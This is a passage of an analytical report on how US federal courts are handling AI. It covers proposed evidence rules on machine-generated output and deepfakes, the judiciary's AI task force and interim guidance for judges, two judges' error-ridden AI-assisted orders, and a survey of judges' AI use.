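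Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that "taken literally, a computer printout" would qualify. Others found the exemption for simple scientific instruments vague. Capra accepted both points. His redraft covers the product of "artificial intelligence", which Furman said would make clear that the rule does not cover faxes, emails or data copied from a phone. It also replaces the exemption with an exception for facts so well established that a court can take judicial notice of them, meaning accept them without proof. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps.

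Capra took the definition of the new term from a 2020 statute. It covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, that might include a thermostat, so the redraft may not have solved the problem. The condition that Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same evidence probably does more to exclude trivial cases.

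The Justice Department opposed the rule altogether. It argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department drew a full-page diagram to show that the rule "would serve little purpose". At the committee's May meeting, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

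The same argument that existing rules are enough prevailed in the Fifth Circuit, but it is weaker here. The appellate rules clearly let a court punish a lawyer for inventing a case, but Rule 702 is written for witnesses, and a party that offers a printout without an expert can say it has no witness. Rule 611 lets a judge ask for more but doesn't require the judge to do so. The Department also has an interest in the outcome, because its prosecutors would have to meet the new tests.

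The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem the rule addresses already exists, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that defenders were seeing machine-generated evidence in their cases. She used the example of Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones, to show where the rule should apply. A straight copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if someone feeds the copy to an AI tool that infers who the owner's associates are, the result is an opinion. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions influenced the redraft, said that a judge could currently admit such an opinion through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

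Capra's cases give this only partial support. *Gafford* involved a tracking device, *Gatlin* was about an arrest, and the judge in *Gogic* excluded the evidence. The cases show that the rules have a gap, but not that courts often admit unreliable AI opinions because of it.

Some commenters thought a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to call one, the opposite of what the committee intended. Some wanted to require an expert in every case. Software, unlike an expert, cannot be cross-examined. John Siffert, a lawyer on the committee, made a similar point with two co-authors in a December 2025 article that Capra's memo reproduces. Under Rule 702, the expert who persuades the judge usually also testifies before the jury, but under Rule 707 the jury might see only the output, perhaps with testimony from a technician who did not know how the system reached it.

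Capra gave the committee three versions to choose from:

| Version | When a party would need an expert |
|---|---|
| One | Always, to satisfy the judge that the output is reliable |
| Two | Ordinarily, to satisfy the judge, though other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances |
| Three | Always, both to satisfy the judge and to testify at trial |

The third version would make Rule 707 largely redundant, since a party that must always call an expert is already subject to Rule 702. The committee preferred the second version. Capra argued that good validation studies might establish a system's reliability without an expert, and that this might become more common as the technology improves.

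Such studies are better evidence about a method than about a particular use of it. In the Gatlin example, a study could show that the software rarely errs, but prosecutors would still need a witness to show what the officer had done with the photograph.

Validation also matters because it may be impossible to explain how an AI system reached its answer. Under the redraft's explanatory note, judges should exclude unexplained output in most cases, but a party can overcome the problem if an expert describes the system's training and proves a low error rate. In an article that Capra excerpts, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney borrow a comparison from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say that most people would rather board an aircraft that had made 100 safe flights than an untested one with a detailed explanation of why it was safe.

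However, the tests have to resemble the case. Another article in the memo describes a system that learned to tell huskies from wolves by detecting snow, which tended to appear in the husky pictures. It would have done well on similar pictures but failed on a husky in a garden. The note's questions therefore include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

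A few commenters wanted Rule 707 to have its own standards. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet argued that readers should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit algorithms. Capra replied that the same software would then be subject to different standards depending on whether an expert relied on it. But he agreed to write the four requirements into Rule 707 so that readers would not have to look them up in Rule 702. The redraft also requires a party to give reasonable notice that it intends to offer AI evidence.

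### A deepfake rule in reserve

Rule 707 deals with output that everyone agrees came from AI. A deepfake is audio, video or an image fabricated or altered with AI to pass for genuine, so the dispute is over whether AI was used at all. Under Rule 901, a video can usually go before a jury once a witness says she recognises the people in it. This is poor protection against deepfakes, because she would also recognise the people in a convincing fake.

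The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) with a two-step burden. First, the party challenging an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. Calling it a deepfake is not enough. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Recognising the people in it would ordinarily no longer be enough. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still tell the jury it is fake.

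Capra told the committee that the draft would change the results of two recent cases. In the first, a New York appeals court had excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making parties always prove that their evidence was not fake. The draft would put the first burden on the challenger. In the second, a federal court in Virginia faced a credible deepfake challenge but accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient authentication. Under the draft, the judge would have had to decide whether the video was probably genuine.

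The first step, an initial showing, could be too hard or too easy. Shapiro asked how anyone could make that showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Furman thought a defendant might manage it by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Both could be right, because a defendant can swear, truthfully or not, that he was somewhere else, but a company faced with a fake recording of strangers has no firsthand knowledge to offer.

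Capra has since proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the item. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of them concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. This partly answers Shapiro, because a judge can examine a file's history without being able to spot a fake by eye, but relying on that history also favours whoever holds the records.

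The committee has held the draft in reserve because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. To find out how many had, the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges in January 2026, along with two specialised courts. Of those surveyed, 931 responded, or 45 percent. Only 15 judges, or 1.6 percent, reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of them had seen it once. Of the judges with no such experience, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing before considering a challenge, much as the draft does, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

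The survey counted challenges, so it could not detect a fake that nobody questioned. One judge's response described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped the charges, and the fabrication first emerged in open court at the informant's sentencing for obstruction. As Brinsa notes, nobody has established that generative AI produced the material. The case still shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment without a judge ruling on its authenticity.

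Opponents on the committee replied that courts have long dealt with forgeries and that offering fake evidence is a crime. Furman thought deepfakes differ because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to a jury. The committee planned to perfect the wording so that the rule would be "ready to go without delay" if the problem grew. But a finished draft would still have to go through public comment and the later stages of rulemaking. At the May meeting, Furman said Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer.

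### Where the two drafts stand

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send Rule 707 forward. The changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers before asking for one. They postponed both AI rules to a conference at their fall meeting. The Standing Committee, formally the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), met on 3 and 4 June, but the AI rules were not up for approval because Furman's report had listed them only as information items.

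The fall meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Capra's memo for the meeting still called Rule 901(c) a working draft, and the committee had not approved the rule. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* had urged members to consider whether either rule was necessary.

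In early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project but had not formally abandoned it. Law360 listed the obstacles as the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is a revised draft awaiting a decision on republication, Rule 901(c) is an unpublished working draft, and neither binds any court. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. If the committee publishes it in summer 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 December 2029.

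## The 2025 task force and interim guidance for judges

Standing orders on AI apply to people who file documents, and Rule 707 would apply to evidence. Neither covers whether the law clerks who help judges with research and drafting may ask a chatbot for help with an opinion. Roberts had predicted that AI would change judicial work, especially in the trial courts, but at first judges had little official advice about using it themselves.

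Some judges wrote their own guidance. Early in 2025, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Grossman, Dixon and Goddard, 2025) offered judges guidelines for using AI responsibly. The guidelines came from members of an American Bar Association working group and represented only the members' views, so they had no official standing.

At about the same time, Judge Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office, set up an advisory AI task force. Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) mentioned it on 7 April. Conrad described it in a letter of 21 October 2025 to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Its members are judges, court managers, and technology and chambers staff from every type of federal court. He asked them to identify the issues AI raises for the judiciary and recommend new or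 updated policies.

Conrad attributed the need to the spread of tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini and to the AI features in legal research products. He did not mention Roberts's report. His office had been warning courts since 2024 about AI's risks to sensitive information, judicial opinions and procurement.

The task force is also separate from the Judicial Conference committees that Roberts had expected to consider AI. He had named the committee on court administration and case management as one of them, but at the Conference's September 2025 meeting it reported on topics such as case-management software and bankruptcy assignments, and not on AI (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2025).

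### What the guidance recommends

The task force's interim guidance went to all federal courts on 31 July 2025. In Conrad's summary, its main recommendations are:

- Do not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- Use extreme caution if AI is helping with a novel legal question.
- Review and independently verify everything an AI tool produces.
- Remember that anyone who uses AI, or approves its use, is accountable for the work.
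- Consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom, given ethical duties, local rules and confidentiality.
- Consider, as a court, defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

The guidance also includes advice on buying AI tools, protecting the judiciary's data and educating staff. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the guidance as voluntary, and Conrad's summary supports this. A judge can follow the guidance by considering whether to disclose AI use and deciding against it, whereas a lawyer filing a brief in the Northern District of Texas must disclose it. Each court decides which tools to approve, what staff may do with them and whether to adopt any rules at all. Conrad described no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

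The advice on core functions leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some judges who adopted AI early have had it draft opinions, but only after deciding the case independently. On a narrow reading of the advice, this delegates no core function. But judges sometimes discover while writing that their reasons don't support the result they had in mind, and they are less likely to discover this if they start from a fluent draft.

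The judiciary has not published the full text. A spokesperson declined to give FedScoop a copy for its article *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, and InternetUA, summarising a Reuters report, described the text as still unpublished in September 2026. England and Wales, by contrast, publish their AI guidance for judges, most recently updated in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Withholding advice that Conrad called general and non-technical is hard to justify, and it prevents litigants from checking whether a judge has followed it.

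### The Neals and Wingate orders

The guidance became public because two federal trial judges had issued orders containing AI errors. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, a suit involving a drug company. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about its mistakes, which Grassley (2025) listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that nobody had alleged they made, and it quoted words that did not appear in the decisions cited. It also described motions to dismiss as denied when judges had granted them. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July and issued a new one on 19 August.

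On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. His order named people who weren't parties, misquoted the law and referred to four individuals who don't appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. He replaced the order on 23 July, and on 1 August he described the mistakes as "clerical" and declined to explain them.

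Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. He asked whether anyone had used AI or given it confidential information, who had checked the orders, and whether the judges would put the originals back on the public docket. He argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings are binding. His letter to Neals contained two errors. Grassley named Wingate in a footnote as the judge in *CorMedix*, and he wrote that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. The August opinion did mention it in a footnote, but only to say that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", with nothing about false quotations or AI.

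The judges replied through Conrad, and Grassley released their letters and Conrad's on 23 October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. This broke the school's rules and Neals's own policy, which he had until then given to staff only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information from the docket. Both said that an early draft had skipped the usual review and called it "a draft that should have never been docketed". The identical wording suggests they did not prepare their replies entirely separately.

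Neither judge said how an unreviewed draft was issued in his name. Neals's account also explains some errors better than others. Legal research could produce a false quotation from a case, but it is a less obvious source of a false quotation from the defendants. Wingate said that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not a flaw in the core legal reasoning. That description understates the error, since he misquoted the law he was blocking.

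Neither order breached the interim guidance, because Neals issued his 31 days before it went out and Wingate issued his 11 days before. Had it been in force, both episodes would have breached the recommendation to verify AI output independently, and both judges would have been accountable for the result. It is less clear that they would have breached the others:

| Recommendation | Neals's opinion | Wingate's order |
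|---|---|---|
| No delegation of core functions | Not on his account, since the intern used AI for research | Not on his account, since the clerk used AI to synthesise the docket |
| Extreme caution on novel questions | No sign that the intern asked one | Possibly a novel case, but no sign that the clerk asked AI about the law |
| Consider disclosure | Probably, since the intern told nobody | Unclear, since Wingate did not say whether the clerk told him |
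| Local definition of permitted tasks | Neals had banned generative AI orally | Wingate mentioned no AI policy |

The first row depends on the judges having made the decisions themselves. If an order takes effect before the judge has properly reviewed it, drafting the order is largely the same as deciding it.

The two judges' faulty orders can't have led to the task force, which was at work by April. They may have hastened the interim guidance, which went out eight days after both judges had removed the orders.

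Within 18 months of Roberts's report, the *CorMedix* opinion came close to fulfilling Butterick's prediction of a hallucination in a published decision. The difference is that, by Neals's account, the errors reached publication because nobody carried out the human checks, not because the checks missed them.

Neals responded by putting his ban on generative AI in research and drafting into writing. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final one. Wingate's remedy fits the problem better because checking the printouts can expose a false quotation whether a person or AI invented it, while the intern had already ignored Neals's ban once. The ban's boundary is also unclear, because Neals exempts ordinary research tools with unavoidable AI features, and his own citation checker uses AI. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders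 Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought Neals had drawn the wrong lesson and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

### How many judges use AI

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University emailed a survey to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 112 of them, or 22.3 percent, answered. Its co-authors include Xavier Rodriguez, the judge who had suggested alternative wording to the Fifth Circuit.

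Just over 60 percent of those who answered had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 22.4 percent used AI weekly or daily, while 19.6 percent used it monthly and another 19.6 percent "rarely". The other 38.4 percent had never used any of the tools listed. The most widely used tools were Westlaw's AI research, at 38 percent, and ChatGPT, at about 29 percent, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

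The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent. Fewer than 5 percent said they used AI to inform or make decisions, the use closest to what the task force warned against. That figure probably depends on how judges understood the question, since legal research is meant to inform decisions.

About a third of the judges allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI. Another 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it without prohibiting it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. The task force had recommended educating staff about AI, but more than four months later 45.5 percent of judges said court administrators had provided no training, and 15.7 percent weren't sure. Three-quarters of those offered training attended, so lack of interest was not the main obstacle.

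The survey sampled judges at random, but those who replied may differ from those who did not. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to answer, while those who use it may have been reluctant to say so a few weeks after Neals and Wingate had to explain themselves to a senator. Only six appeals judges replied, and the researchers treat their answers as anecdotal. The survey is good evidence that AI use is common in chambers and that policies vary, but the 60 percent figure is not a precise estimate for the whole judiciary.

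Some judges have gone further in using AI than most of those surveyed. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Other judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Research during a hearing could avoid a delay, but it leaves little time for the independent checking that the task force recommends.

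### AI in the appeals courts

AI misuse was among the main topics when judiciary leaders met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. After that month's Judicial Conference meeting, Sidney Thomas, the Ninth Circuit judge who leads the task force, said its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the interim guidance, according to InternetUA's summary of the Reuters report. The issues included information security, ethics training, probation and the work of public defenders.

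Thomas described uses of AI that do not involve deciding cases. In the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals the previous year, often by hand, and the court uses AI to turn handwriting into readable text. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against local procedural and technical requirements, though the software does not reject appeals. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, explained that clerks can then tell people to correct and refile a document.

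These tools give courts the kind of help with paperwork that Roberts had hoped AI would give people who can't afford a lawyer. But if the software misreads a date or drops a "not" from a handwritten brief, the typed version will look more reliable than the original. Staff can guard against this by keeping the original with the typed version and checking important passages against it, which takes less time than deciphering every page.

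### Binding rules or local experiment

In a speech reported in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley urged every federal judge, the Administrative Office and the Judicial Conference to go beyond advice and adopt formal measures. Rodriguez said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts was still responsible for its own AI policy as of June 2026.

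By contrast, the New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets mandatory rules for its workforce. All judges and staff must take training, and employees may not enter confidential information into a generative AI program that the court system does not manage, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*.

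In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin (2026) argue that judges face an unsatisfactory choice of AI products and need a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. The Neals and Wingate episodes offer little support for this proposal, since both judges said their staff had entered no confidential information, and a secure model can still invent a quotation. But chambers handle sealed files and unreleased opinions, and the survey suggests that many judges use ChatGPT, so the courts should give them a secure alternative before a leak happens.

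The argument for letting courts experiment locally is that they have different needs and can learn from each other. Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who leads the judiciary's AI pilot, told FedScoop that the judiciary's decentralised structure is a strength because one court can test something and others may then adopt it. A court with thousands of handwritten appeals has reason to try tools that a bankruptcy court doesn't need.

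Unless courts learn from one another's results, each of the 94 districts could make the same mistake. In October 2025, the task force was still considering whether to recommend a website where courts could share their AI policies and how they use AI. Conrad acknowledged that the judiciary did not systematically track, nationally, how judges responded to AI use in court filings.

The Judicial Conference could also adopt some binding rules without stopping any of the projects Thomas described. It could require someone to check every quotation and citation before a judge issues an opinion, and forbid staff to put confidential material into outside tools. Such rules would not guarantee compliance, as Neals's intern showed, but they would give litigants the same minimum protection whichever judge heard the case. Thomas expects the task force to present further recommendations by about September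 2027, after which they should go on the Conference's agenda.
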